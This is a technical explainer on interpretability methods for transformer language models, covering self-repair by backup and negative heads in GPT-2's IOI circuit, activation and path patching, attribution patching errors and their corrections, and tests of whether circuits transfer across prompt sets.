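It is not clear what the backup heads detect. When McDougall and colleagues removed the residual stream direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from the signal reaching the backup heads' queries, most of these heads contributed about as much as before. The signal must therefore be mainly in other directions, which DLA largely ignores, so a name mover's DLA may be a poor guide to how strongly it holds the backup heads back. Even the negative heads relied partly on these other directions.

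Copy suppression also makes the two negative heads partly interchangeable. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, run on its own, had a logit difference of about 3.1. Removing 10.7 gave 3.27 and removing 11.10 gave 3.13, but removing both gave 4.07. Removing 10.7 leaves more for 11.10 to suppress, while removing 11.10 has little effect because 10.7 has already done much of the suppression. Someone who removed the heads one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

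Dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, can't fully explain backup behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspected it was the cause, but Pythia models trained without dropout also show self-repair on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models too, though it was weaker.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found compensation outside the IOI task. When they removed whole layers from a model answering factual prompts, later layers partly compensated.

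Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect with single heads and general text. They tested several sizes of Pythia, two sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 7B, using up to a million tokens from The Pile, a large text collection. For each head, they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the correct next token's logit. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DLA}_{\text{head}}$$

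Suppose a head contributes 0.5 logits and its replacement contributes nothing. If nothing else responds, the correct token's logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The signs reverse for a head that lowers the correct token's logit. Replacing such a head should raise the logit, so a negative value means that the rest of the model offset some of the rise. For a head that raises the logit, a negative value means that replacing it also reduced later components' contribution to the logit, an effect Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

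Many heads in the later layers of every model showed some self-repair when it was averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M were plotted on 5,000 tokens each. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 were repaired on average, but the amount of repair ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed. When the repair exceeded the contribution, replacing a helpful head improved the prediction. Head 20.14 made substantial direct contributions, but their size had no clear relationship to how much replacing the head hurt the prediction.

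The average amount of repair therefore can't be used to correct a result for one prompt. Even if later components offset 60% of a head's loss on average, they may offset none of it on that prompt.

### Repair through the normalisation scale

Some self-repair involves no response from later heads or MLPs. In Pythia models, the attention heads and MLP in each layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for such heads too. The formula for the effect of a changed scale, applied here to the whole logit, becomes

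$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DLA}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the normalisation scales before and after the replacement, and the logit is the original one. Removing a head often shortens the stream and so lowers the scale, which enlarges everything that remains.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02 (invented numbers). Rescaling adds 0.2 to the existing logit, and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the loss. The effect on a logit difference is smaller. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the IOI task is 3.56, so the same rescaling adds only 0.07.

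How often the scale falls depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda measured this for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, again on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most.

| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which $\sigma/\sigma'$ exceeded 1 |
|---|---|
| Its output on unrelated text | 90.66% |
| Its average output | 98.75% |
| Zeros | 100% |

The researchers chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages may be lower for other heads. The percentages measure only how often the scale fell, not how much of the loss this recovered. When the researchers replaced a helpful head's output with zeros, the effect was sometimes large enough to raise the correct token's logit.

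Across many layers and models, rescaling recovered an average of roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this a rough indication. On some tokens, the repair was many times larger than the contribution, so they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling typically recovers about a third of a contribution, or that it recovers all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head contributed 1 logit and later changes repaired 0.5, including 0.3 from rescaling, then rescaling recovered 30% of the contribution but made up 60% of the repair.

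### Neurons that stop erasing

Other repair comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a neuron that depends on it subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Removing head 0.2 in GELU-4L would also cause it, since the six heads that erase its output would have nothing to erase.

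One study replaced the output of head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP in Pythia-160M. On the tokens where that MLP compensated most for the change, the neuron responsible for the most repair had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and it lowered the logit less after the replacement. The MLP as a whole nearly always supported the correct token, so measuring only its total contribution would have hidden this neuron's effect.

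A few neurons can provide much of this compensation. In Llama 7B, a single one of the final MLP's 11,008 neurons compensated for at least 10% of head 30.8's contribution on more than 40% of the tokens where that head contributed most. The neurons that compensate vary between prompts. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

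Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final MLP layer changed their contributions by small amounts that largely cancelled. The few neurons with the largest repairs can therefore appear to explain more than 100% of the total repair.

### Repair or artefact

Replacing one head's output can create a combination of activations that no ordinary text would produce. The model was not trained on such combinations, so its response may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of these unusual activations. Rescaling is the clearest example, because it follows from the arithmetic of normalisation and needs no mechanism for detecting a missing head. Rushing and Nanda recommend not replacing outputs with zeros, holding the normalisation scales fixed, or changing only selected paths out of a head.

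They also suggest an explanation for the rest, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job, each responding only when its input indicates that the job is not yet done. The first one does the job, and its output keeps later heads from repeating it. If the first head is missing, a later one does the job instead, so no head would need to exist specifically as a spare.

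Some of their evidence fits this hypothesis. The backup name movers copied names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. In GPT-2 medium, adding three times head 21.1's own output to its input reduced its direct contribution, as would be expected if the head writes less when its output is already present. But previous-token and induction heads did not seem to have replacements, and the S-inhibition heads belong to a chain of steps that other layers can't easily repeat. The hypothesis may therefore apply mainly to late heads that write directly to the output, which DLA also measures best.

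### Removing a head compared with corrupting the prompt

Knocking out the name movers leaves the rest of the IOI circuit intact. The earlier heads still signal that "John" occurred twice, and the backup heads can use that signal to promote "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Alice" also makes the name movers promote "Mary" less, but by removing that signal. The backup heads then lack it too, so the knockout results give little reason to expect them to compensate.

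A corruption also changes many heads at once, so it is hard to tell why a head has become more active. Suppose head 10.10's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the name movers' contributions fall (invented numbers). Any of three changes could produce this +0.6 attribution shift. The name movers may have stopped suppressing head 10.10, which would be compensation. The S-inhibition heads may instead have redirected its attention, or the tokens it reads may contain different information. Those two changes would be responses to the corrupted prompt that don't depend on the name movers.

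Changes in the negative heads' attribution are just as ambiguous. If head 10.7 lowers the "Mary" logit less on the corrupted prompt, the name movers may have written less of "Mary" for it to suppress, or the corruption may have shifted its attention through a path that doesn't involve the name movers.

### Recovery from damaged text

Damage that leaves the right answer unchanged, such as a typo, is a closer parallel to self-repair, because the model can still succeed. Garg and Beck (2026) studied this kind of recovery in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* and treated it as related to self-repair but distinct. They tested five pretrained models from the Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. They deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", scrambled their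 letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences. They did not alter the answer choices or, in reading passages, the answer itself.

They also trained two small transformers without MLPs, one with 4 layers and one with 10, to continue undamaged arithmetic sequences, then tested them on sequences with some numbers replaced by zeros or other wrong values. The 10-layer model got 94.9% of answers right with 10% of the numbers set to zero, 67.0% with 30%, and 22.6% with 50%.

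A correct answer doesn't prove that a model reconstructed the missing text. A sequence with a tenth of its numbers missing still shows its pattern. One damaged science question read "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?", with choices including "dry palms" and "wet palms". A model could use the remaining words to choose "dry palms" without reconstructing the question.

Garg and Beck ran each model on damaged text and restored the clean activations at either the damaged or the intact positions to see where the damage mattered. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, restoring a damaged position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers almost all of the effect was at the final position. In the pretrained models, the effect also moved from damaged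 to intact positions, at depths that varied by task. The test on those models covered only replaced and misspelt words, because the tokens in the clean and damaged text had to align.

Much of this pattern would appear even without any recovery. In the first layer, the damage has barely reached the vectors at intact positions, so restoring them can't change much. After the last layer, only the vector at the final position can affect the next token. Any influence of the damaged words on the answer must therefore move towards the final position, whether the model succeeds or fails. Garg and Beck also averaged the absolute size of the changes, which doesn't show whether restoring a position helped.

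Their comparison of successes and failures is more informative about recovery. When the 10-layer model answered correctly, its vector at the final position had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the clean-run vector in every layer. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. So when this model recovers, many heads probably contribute roughly what they usually do, rather than a new set of heads taking over. The difference was weaker and less consistent in the pretrained models, especially with misspellings and irrelevant sentences.

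Garg and Beck also tested whether recovery depended on particular heads, but only in the 10-layer model. They disabled some or all of the eight heads in one layer at a time by making them attend equally to the current position and every earlier one. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over layers.

| Numbers set to zero | No heads disabled | 4 heads | 6 heads | All 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
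| 10% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.953 |
| 30% | 0.670 | 0.683 | 0.653 | 0.650 |
| 50% | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.225 |

No single layer's attention patterns can be essential when 10% of the numbers are zeros. If disabling one of the ten layers reduced accuracy to zero, the average could not exceed 0.90. Smaller losses in particular layers might not show in the averages. The published standard deviations don't reveal them either, because they match the spread of right and wrong answers on individual sequences, not differences between layers. The disabled heads still passed on an average of what they read. Because other layers could have compensated for them, the test can't distinguish heads that are unnecessary for recovery from heads that the model can replace.

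### Separating compensation from a direct response

A researcher can separate the two explanations for head 10.10's rise by changing the prompt and the name movers' output independently. Only name movers 9.6 and 9.9 can affect head 10.10's input, because 10.0 is in the same layer as 10.10. The researcher runs each prompt twice, giving head 10.10 those two heads' output from the clean run once and from the corrupted run once. The rest of its input comes from the prompt being run. The table shows two invented sets of possible results.

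| Prompt | Name movers' output received by 10.10 | 10.10's DLA if it compensates | 10.10's DLA if it responds directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clean | corrupted | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Corrupted | clean | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The total shift is +0.6 in both columns. In the first column, switching to the corrupted name movers' output adds 0.5 on either prompt, and everything else adds 0.1. In the second column, the switch adds 0.1 on either prompt, and everything else adds 0.5. In a real model, the name movers' effect may differ between the two prompts. If it does, the researcher should report both values. All four DLA values should use the same normalisation scale.

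McDougall and colleagues ran the clean-prompt half of such a test on the negative heads. In the negative heads' input only, they replaced the name movers' output with output from a sentence about three unrelated people. The negative heads normally attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John". After the replacement, the average difference in attention fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10, so losing the name movers' signal is enough to remove nearly all of this preference. The experiment measured attention instead of DLA. It also left out the other half of the test, restoring the name movers' clean output on a corrupted prompt, which would show whether corruption also changes the negative heads by another route.

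A later head's response to the name movers counts as compensation only if it offsets the change in their contribution. If their support for "Mary" falls and the later head's support falls as a result, the later head has added to the loss. The researcher should also check whether mixing two runs is enough to disturb the later head. They can do this by patching in the name movers' output from another clean prompt that has the same names in the same roles but a different place and object. If that changes head 10.10's contribution by several tenths of a logit, a shift of 0.5 in the main test is weak evidence of compensation.

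## Testing by intervention whether a changed or stable head matters

An attribution shift measures only the direct effect of a change in a head's output on the answer's score, leaving out any effect through later heads and MLPs. A head's attribution can therefore shift a lot with almost no effect on the answer, or hardly shift even when the change in the head's output reverses the answer. Activation patching measures the direct and indirect effects together by copying a head's output from one run into another and recomputing the later layers.

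### Patching in both directions

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run one of the prompts again, replacing the chosen head's output with the one saved from the other prompt.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the logit difference with its value before the replacement.

Copying a head's clean output into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that output is enough to restore the clean answer. Copying the head's corrupted output into the clean run, which they call noising, tests whether the model needs the clean output to keep its answer. They warn that the results of the two tests are not symmetric.

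In this invented example, only heads A and B matter. The logit difference is 4 when both heads' outputs are clean and 0 when both are corrupted. The table shows the effect of patching A alone.

| How the heads combine | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the model needs both clean outputs | 0 | −4 |
| OR: either clean output is enough | +4 | 0 |
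| Their contributions add up | +2 | −2 |

With an AND, restoring either head alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted. With an OR, corrupting either head alone does nothing because the other is still clean. Patching single heads in only one direction would therefore miss both heads in one of these arrangements. Patching the two heads together changes the logit difference by 4 in every row.

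Real heads usually fall between these cases. A name mover and its backups form a partial OR. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that later components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution, which leaves about 30% for patching to detect. The two heads in the fruit-list example form a partial AND, since restoring both recovered far more than twice as much as restoring one.

Restoring and corrupting also give different results when heads form a chain. A name mover's clean output already reflects the signal from the S-inhibition heads, so restoring it can bring back the answer even while the S-inhibition heads are still corrupted. Corrupting any head in the chain can break the answer. Restoring therefore tends to find one cross-section of a circuit, while corrupting can find every stage. A head whose clean output restores the answer does so only in combination with earlier heads'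 work and everything the two prompts share.

### From the attribution shift to the total effect

Patching has an exact link to direct logit attribution (DLA). Suppose the researcher copies head $h$'s corrupted output into the clean run, but only the logits receive it. Every later head and MLP still receives the clean output, and the normalisation scale stays at its clean value $\sigma$. The final residual stream then changes only by the difference between the head's two outputs, $a'_h - a_h$, so the logit difference changes by

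$$\Delta_h = \frac{\bar{w} \cdot (a'_h - a_h)}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the centred answer direction. This is the head's attribution shift in a fixed-answer comparison, with both runs divided by the clean scale. Patching this path therefore provides no evidence that DLA doesn't already provide. Copying the clean output into the corrupted run gives the same quantity with its sign reversed, divided by the corrupted scale instead.

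Ordinary activation patching lets later components respond. If $a^*_c$ is a later component's output in the patched run and $\sigma^*$ is that run's scale, the total effect is

$$\text{total effect} = \Delta_h + \sum_{c} \frac{\bar{w} \cdot (a^*_c - a_c)}{\sigma} + g^*\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^*} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

The sum runs over all later components, and $g^*$ is the projection of the whole patched stream onto the answer direction before scaling. In an invented example, a name mover's shift is −1.8. In response, backup heads add 0.7, negative heads add 0.4, a later MLP subtracts 0.1 and the change in scale adds 0.1. The total effect is −0.7, so self-repair has offset more than half of the direct effect.

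These responses show how later components react when one head changes and the prompt stays clean. They differ from the components' own attribution shifts, which reflect a corrupted prompt changing many heads at once. Total effects also overlap, since if an S-inhibition head acts through a name mover, both heads' total effects include some of the same logits. Attribution shifts over all components add up to the change in the logit difference (apart from the scale and bias terms), but total effects generally do not.

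Path patching measures effects between these two extremes. Wang and colleagues ran the model on both prompts, then ran the clean prompt again with one sending head's output corrupted and every other head frozen at its clean value. They recorded the resulting input to a chosen receiver, such as the name movers' queries. In a final run on the clean prompt, they substituted that input and recomputed everything after the receiver.

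When the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching gives a direct effect that is close but not identical to the attribution shift. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs and layer normalisation, so their figures include the MLPs' responses and the change of scale. Those figures will probably differ somewhat from DLA even if both calculations are correct.

Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look the same under whole-head patching. Head A may affect the answer only through head B, or it may affect the answer directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens its effect. Corrupting only A's direct path to the answer changes the answer in the second arrangement but not in the first.

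### Heads whose shift and total effect disagree

The table gives one example of each combination. The corruption changes the second "John" to "Mary", and both runs use the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".

| | Small total effect | Large total effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Small attribution shift** | An invented head that raises every name's logit equally in both runs | S-inhibition head 8.6 |
| **Large attribution shift** | An invented name mover that shifts by −1.8 while later components add back 1.7 | Name mover 9.9 |

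Zhang and Nanda detected both heads 8.6 and 9.9 by restoring their clean outputs after this corruption. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names as the corruption and patched paths to the logits. Only a few heads had a large direct effect, and the S-inhibition heads were not among them.

The S-inhibition heads matter because their output changes the name movers' queries. That output barely favours either name directly, so the heads' direct logit attribution is small on both prompts. But reversing the position signal alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name.

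Wang and colleagues traced the position signal back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in those heads' output from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. These earlier heads write their output at the second "John", so DLA at the final token does not measure it.

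A stable head needs a different test, because if a head writes the same vector on both prompts, copying its output from one run to the other changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. Heads will often write the same vector after a harmless typo. The invented head that raises every name has no total effect for the same reason, even though the model might answer with something other than a name without it.

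To test whether such a head matters, the researcher can replace its output with its output from a third prompt, such as a sentence about three unrelated people. If the logit difference falls on both the clean and the corrupted prompts, that is evidence that the model uses the head in both. When the two names swap roles, patching between the clean and corrupted runs can test a name mover without a third prompt, because the head can write a different name in each run even if it is stable in an answer-following comparison.

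### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for each head, or for each head at each token position if the researcher wants to know where the head acts. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so a 100-token prompt would need 120,000 patches. Nanda proposed attribution patching, a fast approximation that needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the patches together. He estimates that it takes 30,000 times less compute in this example.

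The backward pass calculates the gradient of the logit difference $L$ with respect to each head's output, meaning how quickly $L$ would change if that output changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the actual change in the output gives the estimate for copying the corrupted output into the clean run:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a'_h - a_h) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_h}$$

For the opposite direction, the researcher calculates the gradient on the corrupted run and reverses the subtraction.

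Attribution patching and DLA measure different things, but the attribution patching estimate includes the attribution shift from DLA. The gradient used in the estimate is a sum over all the routes from the head to the answer. Along the direct route, with the scale fixed, the gradient is exactly $\bar{w}/\sigma$, so that part of the estimate equals the attribution shift. The rest of the estimate covers the routes through later components and the change of scale, and all of the error comes from this part.

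Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe two ways the estimate can miss an important component. The first is when attention is saturated. Suppose a later head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.998 because its score is 6 above the alternatives, and a patch would lower that score by 7 (the numbers in both examples are invented). The weight would fall by 0.73, but the gradient at the starting point is so small that it predicts a fall of only 0.017. Estimating the reverse patch from the corrupted run would predict a rise of 1.38, which is impossible because weights can't exceed 1.

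Attribution patching can also be inaccurate when a head's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is −1.0 and later components add back 0.9, the total effect is −0.1. Overestimating their response by 10% would give −0.01, a tenth of the true effect. Self-repair therefore makes attribution patching less reliable, as well as making ordinary patching harder to interpret.

Kramár and colleagues reduce the saturation error by recalculating the attention weights exactly before using the gradient for the rest of the network. To reduce cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. An effect hidden by one layer's response can then reappear when that layer is blocked. They still recommend actually patching the highest-ranked components. Nanda also describes attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses.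 He reports that it works reasonably well for head outputs but badly for the whole residual stream, where a patch makes a much larger change.

### Measuring and correcting the error

Attribution patching assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the patch. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for the way it changes:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

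Here $\delta$ is the change in the head's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the answer's score with respect to that output. The calculation never has to build this matrix. It needs only the product $H\delta$, which takes one extra backward pass. The correction's size relative to the original estimate gives a reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

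A high score means that the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. If the estimate is 0.2 and the correction is 0.1, the score is 0.5. When the score is near 1, the correction is about as large as the estimate and could cancel it.

The remaining error grows with the cube of the patch size, so a large patch can make the correction overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the patch into several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient and correction at each one. They tested models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

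| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

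The five-step correction works very well for IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama, but leaves most of the error on factual prompts. The type of corruption may explain this difference as much as the task does. The IOI prompts were corrupted by swapping names, and the factual prompts by replacing one token with a random one, which probably disturbs the model more. A researcher still has to patch the important heads for the factual prompts.

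Zhang and Wang also report that a single correction reduces the error for attention heads by 72–90%. That range matches their results for the median over all heads, most of which have little effect. For the five most important heads, the correction reduced the error by 4% to 92% in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task, and more than doubled it in the other, Pythia-410M on IOI.

The reliability score is a useful but rough filter. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. But the rule flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large. These false alarms waste some compute but don't produce wrong conclusions if the researcher patches the flagged heads.

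Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and Wang describe getting every head's correction from the same two backward passes. Taken literally, this would change all the heads' outputs together and mix in interactions between heads. The formula above applies to one head at a time, so it is safer to calculate the correction separately for each flagged head.

### Head 4.11 in the IOI circuit

Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small is the clearest example of a misleading estimate. Over 50 IOI prompts, activation patching gave it an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. A single correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, above the threshold of 0.3.

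Head 4.11 makes a visible difference to the circuit. When Zhang and Wang selected the top 15, 20 or 26 heads by attribution patching, it was the only head missing each time. The corrected ranking included it, even though the correction recovered only 39% of the shortfall in its estimated effect.

Zhang and Wang call head 4.11 a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues identified it as a previous-token head. On sequences of random tokens, heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the highest average attention to the previous token. Zhang and Wang's plot of 4.11 shows a diagonal attention pattern, as a head that always attends one position back would produce. They also swap the labels of name mover 9.9 and negative name mover 10.7.

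The mislabelling affects the explanation but not the measured effects or ranks. Zhang and Wang attribute the poor estimate to an interaction between the name swap and duplicate detection. But 4.11 is a previous-token head, so it acts at the token after the first "John", and its output affects the answer through the induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads in turn. The effect passes through several attention patterns before it reaches the logits, and the gradient can be wrong at each one.

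The result also depends on which names the corruption changes. If it changed only the second "John", everything before that token would be identical in both runs, including the output of 4.11 at the token after the first "John", so patching could not detect the head's known role. An effect as large as 0.765 suggests that the swap also changed the earlier names, or that 4.11 also matters at a later position.

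### Ranking heads without a corrupted prompt

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a corrupted prompt by comparing paraphrases of the same prompt. They calculate the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, average it over the paraphrases, and repeat this for many examples. They then use singular value decomposition to find the main directions that the examples' gradients share, for each layer's attention heads and separately for its MLP. A head ranks highly if its weights account for much of those directions and the layer's gradients point the same way across examples.

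On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the method's top-ten selections contained only heads from the known circuit. This is a good result for a method that ranks heads without corrupted prompts, although Zhang and colleagues still used corrupted activations to evaluate the rankings. The method could suggest which heads to examine, but it can't replace the paired comparison, because a single run gives no attribution shift and the ranking doesn't show which piece of information a head responds to.

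### Testing whether a result transfers

Even a correct patching result applies only to the prompts that produced it. If a head matters on one set of prompts but not on another, the model may process the two sets differently, or the search may have picked one of several equally good sets of components. Makou and colleagues tested these explanations by changing how common the tokens were while keeping the task the same.

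They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", followed later by "A B C", and should produce "D". They sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the models' training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They then searched for circuits by repeatedly removing the connections with the smallest patching effect. They ran three searches for each combination of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and five conditions, which produced 75 circuits.

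Makou and colleagues found circuits with different connections in different bands, and the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. But when they tested the circuits on the other bands, connections found in only one band also improved performance elsewhere. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within the same band also found different circuits, so a difference between the circuits for two bands isn't good evidence of a difference in the model.

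Patching between bands supported this by showing that the models' internal representations were interchangeable. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results for structure and transfer, but did not repeat the other tests.

A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. Disabling components confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules. In those models, the circuit search found differences in both structure and function.

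The positive control shows that the tests can detect two clearly different computations, but not that they can detect a slight specialisation. The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, so it could have missed a smaller one. The circuits also consisted of connections between whole components, so the study could not test whether a head works differently at different token positions or uses different features of its input.

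Circuit accuracy also depends on which connections the evaluation keeps. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, even those the search removed. In this study, doing so raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. With so many extra connections, almost any circuit can do well on every band, which makes the transfer test uninformative.

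### The tests in order

A researcher can combine these methods so that the cheap ones narrow down the candidates for the expensive ones:

1. **Set up the comparison.** Choose the pairs of prompts, answer tokens, activity threshold and stability margin in advance, and set aside some prompts for the final tests.
2. **Calculate DLA on both prompts.** Use a common scale to find the heads whose direct contribution changed and the active heads whose contribution stayed within the margin.
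3. **Look for indirect effects.** In a model as small as GPT-2 small, patch all 144 heads. In a larger model, or to test every token position, use attribution patching and calculate the reliability score for each estimate. This step can find heads such as 8.6 and 4.11, which DLA misses.
4. **Patch the candidates in both directions.** Include the heads with large shifts, large estimated effects or unreliable estimates. Also patch random groups of the remaining heads, as Kramár and colleagues suggest, to estimate how large an effect the screening could have missed.
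5. **Test the stable heads with a third prompt.** Replace their output in both the clean and corrupted runs with output that lacks the information they are supposed to supply.
6. **Patch groups of heads.** Try pairs and whole classes, especially where the two directions disagree, since single patches can miss heads that depend on or replace one another. Include negative heads, because leaving them out can make an incomplete circuit seem to recover the model's full performance.
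7. **Trace the paths.** For each head with a large total effect, patch its connections to the logits and to later heads' queries, keys and values separately.
8. **Test for transfer.** Repeat the main patches on the reserved prompts, then on new templates, names and corruptions. If different heads seem to matter on two families of prompts, test each set of heads on the other family before concluding that the model uses a different mechanism for each.
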